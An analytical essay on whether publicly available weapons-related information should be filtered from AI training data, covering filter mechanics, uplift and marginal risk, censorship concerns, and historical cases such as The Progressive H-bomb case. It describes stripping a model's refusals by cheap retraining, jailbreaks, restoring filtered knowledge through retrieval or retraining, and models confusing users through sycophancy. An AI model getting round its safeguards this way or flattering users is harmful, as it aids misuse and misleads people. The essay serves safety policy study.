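# Should publicly available information be filtered from AI training data?

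## How training-data filters work and what counts as public

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that developers collect before training begins. Some developers remove documents about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from that text, on the theory that a model that never saw them will be less useful to someone who wants to build such a weapon. They do this with a pretraining data filter, which scores documents before the model's main training and removes those it rates as hazardous. A common objection, known here as the already-public argument, is that anyone can look these documents up, so removing them from a training set prevents no harm. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how the filters work and of the different things "public" can mean.

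### Where the text comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much technical knowledge, because these help it predict the next token. Later stages, which train it to follow instructions or refuse some requests, use far less text.

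Most training text comes from the web. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages, grows by 3 to 5 billion a month and leaves out pages that require a login. Companies rarely publish the exact mix they train on, so the best figures come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 76.1% Common Crawl pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, about 7% code from GitHub, and small amounts of mathematical web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four open training mixes, in which general web text makes up between 77% and 100%.

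Developers discard most of the raw data they collect, and did so long before anyone worried about weapons. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on about 3 billion, after removing spam, adult pages, duplicates, non-English text and badly written text. A hazard filter adds one more step to this process.

### The filter, step by step

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how filters work with a harmless example, one meant to pick the educational pages out of a 15-trillion-token web collection.

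They started with written instructions for scoring a page's educational value from 0 to 5, adding points as the page met successive conditions. The instructions emphasized school-level knowledge so that highly technical pages would not crowd out the rest. The equivalent in a filter for dangerous material is the hazard criterion, the written rule for which content to remove. It's harder to write because much of the relevant science is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

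Penedo and colleagues then created labelled examples by having a large language model score 460,000 pages according to their instructions. Applying a written rule still leaves room for judgement. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that human annotators given the same criterion scored pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the labelling model did. Those pages were chosen because rewording them had shifted the filter's score a lot, so the typical gap may be smaller.

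Developers don't have the large model score every document, mainly because of the cost. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes a filter for removing text above primary-school level, estimates that labelling just the educational subset of this collection would cost about $46 million. Developers instead train a classifier, a much smaller program that learns from the labelled examples to imitate the large model's scores. Penedo and colleagues used 410,000 of their labels for training and kept back 50,000 to check the result. Their classifier then scored every document in the collection, which took 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips.

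The last choice is the threshold. Penedo and colleagues kept pages scoring 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens out of 15 trillion. A hazard filter instead removes documents that score above the threshold. Any threshold misclassifies some documents, and a stricter one removes more hazardous text but also discards more useful text. *LittleLearner* used a very strict threshold. On two sets of test documents, its filter let through almost nothing above primary-school level but also removed well over half of the primary-school texts it was meant to keep. Some of this loss comes from removing whole documents because of a few passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens instead.

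After removal, the developer trains the model from scratch on what remains, so a developer who later changes the criterion needs another training run to see the effect.

Filters for weapons material follow the same steps, as in the one that Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built at Anthropic and describe in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, added a first stage that takes little compute. They listed roughly 6,000 technical terms and kept any document containing fewer than two of them. This word matching alone cleared more than 91% of the pretraining text. A classifier can then check the remainder, but for most of their training text they skipped that step and removed everything the list caught, 8.42% of documents. This also removed plenty of harmless biology text, as EleutherAI, which co-led the work,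 acknowledges in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*. The group deliberately erred towards removing too much.

It is hard to tell from outside how many companies do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes training-data curation in a first line of defence, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. Safety filtering can also target material unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists duplicates, adult content and personal data among what its developer filtered, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

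### The trouble with exempting public text

Consider the ingredients of Olmo 3 again: web pages, PDFs from a crawler that does not bypass paywalls, code from public repositories, Wikipedia. Practically all of it was open to any visitor with a browser. If the developer wrote a hazard criterion with an exemption for information that is already public, the filter would have almost nothing left to remove. The hazardous documents are in the pile *because* they are public. (Companies with private or licensed data would have a little more to filter, though there is no reason to think weapons material is concentrated there.)

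Accepting the already-public argument in full means that weapons filters are close to pointless. The alternative is to decide that "public" is too imprecise a term for the rule.

The Olmo 3 team faced a small version of this problem when its crawler picked up PDFs containing people's names and employers. Those details are normal in a conference paper and no reason to delete it, but in a bank statement they are a privacy breach, even if someone has left the statement on an open website. The team therefore based its filter on whether a type of document is "intended for public dissemination", and this removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage.

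### Five meanings of "public"

The broadest definition of "public" is a legal one. Under US export-control law, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology as published once it is available without restrictions on its further distribution, including through subscriptions open to any buyer and libraries open to the public. Stony Brook University's guidance page *Publicly Available Information* lists textbooks, journal articles, open conferences and issued patents among the forms such information can take, so even an expensive journal that few people outside its field read can count.

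Patent law needs a test for what counts as public because an inventor cannot patent what the public already had. Under the standard in the US Patent and Trademark Office's *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art*, people interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject must be able to locate the document with reasonable diligence. A single catalogued thesis in one university library was enough for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, in *In re Hall* (1986). In the dispute that led to the Federal Circuit's *In re Lister* (2009), the patent office's appeal board took the view that nobody needs to have read the document. But the Federal Circuit has also found that a report in a searchable database was not publicly accessible. Users could search by author or year, but nobody had shown how many reports from that year they would have had to look through, according to JD Supra's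 *Reference Buried in Indexing Blizzard Is Not a Printed Publication*.

That case brings in a second meaning, that a search turns up the document. A third is that it is free to read. A fourth is that people can understand it without specialist training or knowledge of a particular language. The fifth and most demanding is that the information is already assembled in usable form, so readers don't have to collect pieces from many places and work out how they fit together.

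Publicly available documents often differ in how easy they are to obtain and understand. For example, three documents might help a potter who wants a glaze that does not crack as it cools: a 1931 German patent, available free as scanned pages; a recent Japanese journal article behind a paywall, with an English abstract; and a hobbyist's illustrated guide.

| | Legally published | Turns up in an English web search | Free to read | A beginner can follow it | Complete method in one place |
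|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 German patent | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | No | No, covers one step |
| Paywalled Japanese article | Yes | Abstract only | No | No | No, assumes expertise |
| Hobbyist's guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three are already public, but only the last is much help to a beginner. A public document may also be missing from the training data. Olmo 3's developers kept only English text and did not collect text behind paywalls, so neither the patent nor the article would have reached their model. A developer with multilingual data could well have included the patent.

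### Terms for measuring the difference

The already-public argument depends on counterfactual availability, which is how readily a person could get the same usable information without the model in question. Part of this is findability, the probability that a given kind of person, with given tools and time, finds a piece of information *and* recognises it as correct. Our potter, for example, may find six glaze recipes in an afternoon, five of them bad, and be unable to tell which one is good.

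Some of what the potter needs to know is not in any document. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down in full, such as judging by eye whether the glaze on a dipped pot is thick enough. A filter cannot remove the unwritten parts from training data, and a web search cannot find them.

Measuring what a model contributes requires a baseline, meaning the tools, people and date it is compared against. Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than with the baseline tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to harmful tasks in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, where the baseline is people with web search, documentation and other common resources. The term has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organisations count any gain in human performance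 as uplift, others mean assistance to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another.

To decide whether to filter, a developer needs to know the filtering effect as well as the uplift. The filtering effect is the difference in a person's chance of success between using an unfiltered and a filtered model, with the internet available in both cases. Suppose 20% of beginners manage a sound glaze within a week using web search alone, 30% using web search and an ordinary model, and 27% using web search and a model trained without any information about glazes. The ordinary model's uplift is then 10 percentage points, and the filtering effect is 3.

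- Uplift of the unfiltered model = 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points
- Filtering effect = 30% − 27% = 3 percentage points

The model helps beginners quite a lot here, and most of that help remains after filtering, perhaps because it consists of explaining web pages they found themselves. The already-public argument implies that filtering removes almost none of the help, so evidence that models help people does not refute it.

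Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, which is 30/20 = 1.5 in this example. Ratios make different tasks easier to compare, but they can mislead when success is rare. Going from one success in a thousand to five is a ratio of 5 but a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability.

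The filtered model in the example may still be able to use the missing information through retrieval, which means giving a model outside documents while it answers, for example through web search. EleutherAI compares answering with retrieval to an open-book exam and answering without it to a closed-book exam. The filter removed the glaze patent from the training data, but the patent is still on the patent office's website, where a model with a search tool could fetch and translate it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain it, a user could also gather the missing documents and train the model on them. Either way, a person or a search tool must first find the right documents.

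## The argument that public information need not be filtered

A defender of the already-public argument would answer that finding the documents is the easy part. Someone with the skill, equipment and patience to build a weapon will hardly give up at the library. Written out step by step, the argument goes:

1. Anyone can obtain the information without the model.
2. Anyone capable of causing serious harm with it would obtain it.
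3. So removing it from training data prevents no harm.
4. Removing it has costs.
5. So developers should leave it in.

### How well the steps hold

Few people dispute that hazardous documents are online, since that is where the training data came from. The argument depends mainly on the claim about capable people. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 forum essay critical of the case against open-weight models, offers two principles that support this claim. Under the "principle of substitution", a model adds to the danger only if people can't easily get the same information elsewhere. Stopping a model from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia, or even a novel, explains it. Under the "blocker principle", the lack of information must also be a real obstacle. Refined uranium is much harder to get than knowledge of atomic physics, so it makes more sense to control the uranium than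 the textbooks. By the essay's reasoning, if knowledge is 0.1% of the difficulty of building a weapon, a model can remove only that 0.1%.

That last calculation is too simple, because the chances of success at each step of a project multiply. Suppose one person in ten gets the knowledge right, and one in a hundred of those manages the practical work, so that one in a thousand succeeds overall. A model that lets two in ten get the knowledge right doubles the number of successes, even though the practical work is still much harder. This assumes that the people the model helps are as good at the practical work as those who needed no help, which a defender of the argument would doubt.

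Biological attacks have been too rare to show whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back, according to Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, who told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet such attacks are extremely rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. This suggests that most people with the knowledge don't want to misuse it, but it is weaker evidence about whether a lack of knowledge stops people who do want to carry out an attack.

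The word "capable" in the second step is also ambiguous. If it means capable without a model, the step is nearly true by definition but covers only people who need no help. If it includes people who become capable *with* a model, the step is an empirical claim and may well be false.

The third step is the claim that removing the documents prevents *no* harm. If that is true, even a tiny drawback to removal is reason enough to leave them in. But if removal prevents even a little harm, one has to weigh that harm against the drawbacks. *Propaganda or Science* makes this kind of comparison for open-weight models in general. It argues that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, so if open models sped up the cure for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm from even a hundred such attacks. A commenter replied that the relevant comparison is a pandemic, which could kill far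 more people, and that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably be good enough to help with weapons too.

### Four versions of the objection

People who say "it's already public" may mean quite different things, and evidence against one version can leave the others untouched.

Some people argue that a model trained on public information adds no harm because it doesn't let anyone do anything they couldn't already do with the internet. According to the publication Transformer, early scepticism about AI and biological weapons took this form. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting an assembled answer and hunting for the pieces yourself, probably without success.

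Others grant that models help but consider filtering futile, because a model can still obtain the filtered information. It can look the information up, or a user can retrain it on that information. The model may also work some of it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data, and lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved. O'Brien, the lead author of the *Deep Ignorance* study, has since worried in a forum post that the study painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". In hindsight, O'Brien would have stressed that filtering does prevent learning but is "insufficient" for open-weight models.

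One version of the argument is that filtering would take useful information away from legitimate users. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters for harmful content in general, annotators marked 76 sentences as practical how-to information worth keeping. One described how warts are examined, and an annotator objected that patients would lose health information if it disappeared. More effective filtering also tends to remove more useful information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. A broad domain also contains more that doctors and students need. Some experts would accept this loss. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested to Transformer that developers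 leave out all microbiology of infectious diseases. He suspects it is worth making models less useful for some research if they become "very hard to misuse".

Finally, some people object to filtering as censorship. They may accept that a weapons filter prevents some harm but still not want companies, or governments acting through them, to decide which public information to exclude from training.

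### Uplift and the filtering effect

The no-added-harm version of the argument is a claim about uplift, and the futility version is a claim about the filtering effect. People often offer evidence about one as if it settled the other, but the two have different baselines. Uplift is measured against having the internet alone, while the filtering effect is measured against having the internet and a filtered model.

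Suppose that beginners attempt a crystalline glaze, which is much harder than an ordinary one and usually fails. The figures are invented.

| What the beginners use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| The internet alone | 2% |
| The internet and a filtered model | 3% |
| The internet and an unfiltered model | 6% |

The unfiltered model's uplift is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points, and the filtering effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. The missing point is the help that the filtered model still gives:

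- Uplift of the unfiltered model = filtering effect + uplift of the filtered model
- 4 = 3 + 1

Out of 1,000 beginners, 60 would succeed with the unfiltered model. Of those, 20 would succeed with the internet alone, so a filter would not stop them. They are the people the second step of the argument describes, who find what they need regardless. Another 10 would succeed with the help the model can still give after filtering. The filter would stop the remaining 30, half of the total. The second step can therefore be true of some people and false of others, and how much a filter helps depends on how many there are of each.

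The equation also implies that the filtering effect can't be larger than the uplift, as long as the filtered model doesn't leave people worse off than the internet alone. Normally it shouldn't, since they can ignore it. If an unfiltered model provides no uplift, filtering it can't reduce what people are able to do, and the already-public argument holds. A large uplift doesn't settle the question, since a filtered model might help just as much.

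The exception is a filtered model that misleads its user. A model with a gap in its knowledge may fill it with something plausible but wrong, and a beginner may believe it. If only 1% succeeded with the filtered model, its uplift would be −1 point and the filtering effect would be 5 points, more than the unfiltered model's uplift of 4. This is plausible. Transformer reports that when experts tested Google's and Anthropic's models in exercises, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly through sycophancy and a lack of detail. Those results don't show the effect of filtering, though, and a developer could hardly rely on confusion as a safeguard, because a user who notices the errors can go back to the web or try another model.

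### The 2023 dispute

Much of the public debate over these comparisons goes back to an experiment by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, and had them play terrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version refused almost all openly malicious requests. The other had been retrained to remove its refusals, which cost about $200. After one to three hours, nobody had all the necessary information, though one person came very close. When participants missed something, the researchers asked the retrained model the right question themselves, and it could supply the answer each time.

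Everyone in the experiment could also search the web, and no group had the web alone, so the experiment did not measure uplift. It also did not measure the effect of filtering, because that requires a model trained without the documents, and the two models differed mainly in how readily they answered. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that online resources and scientific publications already contained enough information to map out several routes.

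Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argued that even when information is available elsewhere, models simplify it, spare people the search through many pages and help them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that future models would do all this better. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they wrote. If they are right, a model can increase the number of people who try, which the success rate among people already trying would not measure.

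*Propaganda or Science* criticized both the experiment and the wider literature. It traced the biological-risk citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. Apart from statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see, the citations led mostly to a single earlier exercise with students and chatbots, also without a comparison group. *Propaganda or Science* then replaced language models with Google search in the passage about ease. The passage made just as much sense, but nobody would ban search engines because of it.

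The critic was right about the missing comparison, but the search-engine analogy is less decisive. It shows that easier access does not by itself justify a ban, not that search engines never helped anyone do harm. People accept search engines because their benefits outweigh the harm. Filtering is also a much smaller measure than withholding powerful open-weight models altogether, which was the measure in dispute in 2023. A filtered model is still released, without some of its knowledge, so weaker evidence of harm might be enough to justify filtering.

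Gopal and colleagues also trained the compliant model on public virology papers, for about $20, and saw no appreciable improvement. The critic complained that they reported no experiment to support this, but welcomed the implication that if adding papers afterwards does so little, developers can leave virology out of a model and safely release the rest. That doesn't quite follow, because Llama 2's original training data presumably included plenty of biology. Extra papers may improve such a model less than they would improve one trained without the subject.

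Commenters on the essay mostly agreed that the existing experiments gave little evidence either way. Several added that the worry had always been about future models. One supporter of open models expected AI to become useful for making weapons, as it is for most things, but pointed out that paper and electric light are useful for that too. This commenter would see a reason to reconsider if there were evidence that AI helps *more* with weapons than with other work. Another commenter thought the better test was whether a model helps attackers more than defenders.

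### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a general method for making this comparison. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the models add, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

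Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. The one by Gopal and colleagues lacked four steps: the existing risk, evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defence, and the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it is not enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

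The marginal risk framework is often cited in support of the already-public argument, but it doesn't always favour it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, so the capability was in a sense already public. They still found considerable marginal risk, because open image models could produce pictures of specific people and were much easier for non-experts to use, and there were already victims. Ease of use mattered in that case, but this doesn't settle whether it matters as much for weapons, where someone who has the information must still do the practical work.

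The method also works well for filtering. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives as well as with the status quo, and a filtered version of the same model is one such alternative. The marginal risk of leaving hazardous documents in the training data then depends on the effect of filtering. As they acknowledge, the method cannot weigh that risk against the benefits, so it doesn't address the objection about costs.

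*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack over internet access alone. It relied on the few human trials with an internet-only group, which tested models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. It also stressed that information is only an early step in an attack, which also requires materials, laboratory skill and dispersal. For the models of the time, this is about the best support for the argument that training on public information adds no harm. But the paper called it "irresponsible" to dismiss the potential for AI to add to biological risk, and today's models are far stronger.

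Several people from both sides of the 2023 dispute have since worked on filters. Gopal co-authored the Anthropic filtering study by Chen and colleagues. Stella Biderman, who helped write the marginal-risk paper, and Stephen Casper, who helped write the biorisk review, both worked on *Deep Ignorance* with O'Brien and colleagues. In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said data filtration could be "a powerful tool" for balancing safety and innovation in open-source AI. Someone who doubts that open models are dangerous enough to withhold can consistently favour a filter that makes them safer to release.

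Marginal risk remains in use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the harm expected without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends comparing new open models with existing tools, and reports that most evaluations still fail to do so systematically. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, warns of a "slippery slope" if developers compare each open model only with the ones already released, because every step looks small while the total risk keeps growing.

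### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The methods work for any purpose. For example, a classifier that finds weapons documents differs from one that finds criticism of a government only in its labelled examples. Ball and Hackemann cite the Anthropic filtering study as a sign that removing abstract concepts or viewpoints, not just keywords, is becoming more accessible.

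Of the methods the paper examines, filtering before training requires the most resources, because the censor must control the whole training process. It is also the most thorough. The paper notes that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless someone supplies it later, in further training or in the prompt. The paper also considers, without adopting, the view that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, help safeguard freedom, much as VPNs do by letting people get around internet censorship. Jailbreaks cannot recover knowledge the model never learned, so filtering is attractive to censors for the same reason it is attractive as a defense against terrorists.

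Ball and Hackemann, drawing on reporting in the *Financial Times*, describe how Chinese AI companies already remove politically "problematic" material and build lists of forbidden keywords. Western models have also shown signs of self-censorship when people write to them in simplified Chinese, even though their developers never meant to censor anything. This happens because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that language.

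Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and they discuss the reply that censors have other means, such as banning foreign models. This reply is fairly strong for weapons filters. Chinese companies began with keyword lists, which need no safety research, and would keep them even if every Western developer gave up filtering. Better classifiers might still help these companies filter by idea rather than by keyword.

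Someone who argues that filtering is pointless because anyone can look the material up can't also argue that filtering keeps people from knowing it. A training filter leaves every document where it was, so the easier the information is to find, the less anyone loses when a model doesn't have it. But the more people rely on models to find things out, the more a filter can hinder an attacker, and the more power it gives to whoever writes the hazard criterion. Ball and Hackemann cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

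Ball and Hackemann reserve the word "misuse" for alignment that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a powerful few at the expense of everyone else. A narrow rule about weapons does neither, but whoever controls it could broaden it without anyone outside noticing. Ball and Hackemann's proposed safeguards include letting independent auditors see how developers train and align their models, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users can switch.

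## Earlier disputes over weapons information already in print

People made the already-public argument about magazines and scientific journals decades before anyone made it about training data. Those disputes were about whether to print something at all, whereas a training filter leaves every document in print. But they often depended on whether someone who collects, checks and explains public material adds anything to it, which matters for filters too. That question came up over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, a government experiment in bomb design, a paper on the milk supply and two studies of bird flu.

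### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 an editor at *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland and asked it to check the technical details. Morland had worked out, largely from open sources, how a hydrogen bomb operates. The department replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

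In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), the judge summarised the editors' defence as arguing that the article contained only data "readily available to any diligent seeker" and that other countries already had the information or could get it.

The government first disputed that the information was already public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in Morland's manuscript. The government also argued that it could restrict information from public sources once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. On this view, a court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one, not just check whether a fact has appeared in print. This is close to asking about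 counterfactual availability.

Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and temporarily banned publication, as far as he knew the first such order in U.S. history. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in print. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in telling relevant information from irrelevant, and in asking the right questions or guessing well. The public literature suggested several possible designs without giving readers a way to tell which was right, and it did not correctly describe the type the United States used.

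Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time in building a bomb by steering it away from "blind alleys". As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left out of their equations an effect that now looks elementary, and nobody noticed for about a year. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, since that took heavy industry and a team of scientists.

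The judge admitted that the case was close, and decided it partly by comparing the possible mistakes. A nuclear war, unlike a wrongful ban on an article, could not be corrected later. But this reasoning would also justify suppressing almost anything with some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, however small the contribution.

In June the magazine presented better evidence. Two government reports on nuclear weapons, declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Newspapers and magazines had meanwhile printed parts of the story.

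In the District Court's June ruling, Warren kept the ban. He held that the library's mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether anyone from another country had read them. He dismissed the press articles as speculation because they mentioned ideas that might or might not matter, while Morland gave an accurate and detailed account of the ones that did. He quoted an appeals court, which had written in an earlier decision that readers discount a reporter's guess but not the word of an official in a position to know.

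His treatment of the press articles is more convincing than his treatment of the library. Patent courts have counted a single catalogued thesis as public, and by that standard two reports on an open shelf would probably qualify if a reader could find them in the catalogue. The distinction between a guess and a confirmed fact is sound, but it also counted against the lawsuit, because by going to court the government revealed that Morland's account was close enough to the truth to be worth suppressing.

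No higher court ever decided who was right. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote up similar material, newspapers printed it, and the government asked to have the ban lifted. The Seventh Circuit simply dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* printed the article that November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc*). Officials suspected that scientists had been leaking secrets. One person in a press report headed *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* suggested a more innocent explanation, that Hansen might have made the same mistakes as Morland because both had used the same public materials. If so, at least two diligent people could find the material, though Hansen was writing after months of publicity about the case.

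Warren found that some of the ideas were not in print, so his ruling doesn't establish that assembling public facts is enough to create a danger. A language model can collect and explain scattered material for anyone who asks, much as Morland did for his readers. But a model that is often wrong gives its user more guesses, and Warren thought the guesses in the newspapers were nearly worthless. His ruling therefore suggests that how much a model adds depends on how accurate it is and whether the user can judge its accuracy.

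### The Nth Country Experiment

Warren had to guess what capable people could do with the public literature. The government had already tested this for the simpler fission bomb, the kind used in 1945. In the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning the next country to build nuclear weapons. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a few well-trained people could design a credible bomb without any secret information.

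Frank (1967) gives the experiment's rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*. The laboratory picked two recent PhDs in physics, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use any unclassified source they found, and could ask laboratory staff for calculations or the results of imaginary tests. They were also to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the problem.

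The designers and the weapons experts could communicate only in writing. The managers worried that an expert might give something away with raised eyebrows or a look of surprise, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University that has published the surviving records.

The designers finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Dobson later recalled that the report's editor, James Frank, told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

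The experiment tested whether the information was public, so nobody had to claim that it was. The result is good evidence for the first step of the already-public argument, at least for a paper design. It also gives some support to the blocker principle, that missing information matters only if it is a real obstacle. According to the summary report, a plant to make the nuclear material would cost around $60 million and need several hundred people to run it, and the designers did not have to provide any of this.

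The result is much less reassuring about how many people could repeat it. At a later briefing, according to the National Security Archive, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same. Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Even they kept underestimating how long the work would take, and they wrote afterwards that they would have submitted an earlier, cruder design if they had known. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the final version thought the designers were too confident in their prediction of its power.

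The designers' limited opportunity to discuss their work is the part of the record most relevant to language models. In the summary report, Frank wrote that they had missed something vital by not being able to explain and defend their work to equally talented people with other backgrounds. The designers admitted that at first they put off some requests, and never made others, because they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary". Later they lost a good deal of time working out how to phrase their questions and what the written answers meant. Someone using a chatbot can ask a foolish question, get an answer within seconds and ask a follow-up. But the laboratory didn't run a second team that had a knowledgeable colleague to talk to, so nobody knows how much time conversation would have saved. Bad advice from a colleague or a model could also have slowed them down.

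The government always treated the results as sensitive, even though the sources were public. The designers had to protect their notebooks as secret, along with anything they deduced from unclassified material. When the Department of Energy eventually released the reports, its reviewers blacked out even the list of open publications that the three had consulted. Anyone could read those publications, but knowing which ones were useful would have saved a newcomer much of the search. People now also ask AI models to help them choose what to read.

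### The milk-supply paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a mathematical analysis of what could happen if terrorists poisoned the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish it when the US Department of Health and Human Services called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to withdraw it (FAS Project on Government Secrecy, 2005).

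The journal waited a month and then published the article. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, wrote in an accompanying editorial that terrorists would find nothing important in it that they could not already find on the web, and that publication could help with defence. Wein had briefed senior officials and the dairy industry the previous autumn. He told the *Los Angeles Times* (*Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*) that when he heard nothing more, he assumed they had reached the same conclusion. The health department still disagreed with the academy, but the data were not classified, so the department had no power to stop publication.

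*Censoring Science Won't Make Us Any Safer*, an opinion piece from CISAC, Stanford's security centre, defended the paper in broader terms. It argued that trying to suppress such work was out of date, because anyone could find information about microbiology in sources ranging from doctoral theses to school textbooks. That is true of microbiology in general, but a particular analysis may still add something to what the textbooks contain.

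The most direct reply to Alberts came from Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). Detlefsen complained that these debates always seem to end with someone saying that terrorists already know it all. A trained terrorist might, but Detlefsen also worried about misguided or mentally ill people who get their ideas from the news. The story had run in more than 500 newspapers, where it reached people who would never have searched for the information.

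Some of the evidence for this was poor, such as the number of Google results for "copycat" together with "Columbine". Detlefsen also quoted an account of research by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that media coverage mainly affects the methods of people already inclined to commit crimes, rather than creating new criminals. That supports part of the worry, because a method that has been public for years can still become more dangerous when someone looking for one reads about it in a newspaper.

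This worry is about broadcasting, however, and a model mostly responds to what a user asks. Unless it produces ideas unprompted, it is less likely than a front page to suggest a crime to someone who had not thought of it. A model may make more difference to the less able people on Detlefsen's list, who have an idea but could not follow a technical paper. In 2005 they would have had to understand Wein and Liu's mathematics on their own.

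The analysis may also have been badly wrong, a problem that neither Alberts nor the health department dwelt on. Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity scholar at the University of Maryland, disputed several of its main assumptions, including how easily terrorists could get the poison. Detlefsen agreed that the paper exaggerated the danger, and pointed to two government and industry studies that implied a far smaller one. Neither study was available to the public, so Wein and Liu had relied on published research about other foods. Some scientists therefore wanted to rebut the paper rather than censor it.

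A model trained on the public record would have had the same gap. Combining public sources doesn't always give the right answer. An attacker who relied on such a model might be misled, and a dairy company might spend money defending against the wrong thing.

### The bird flu papers

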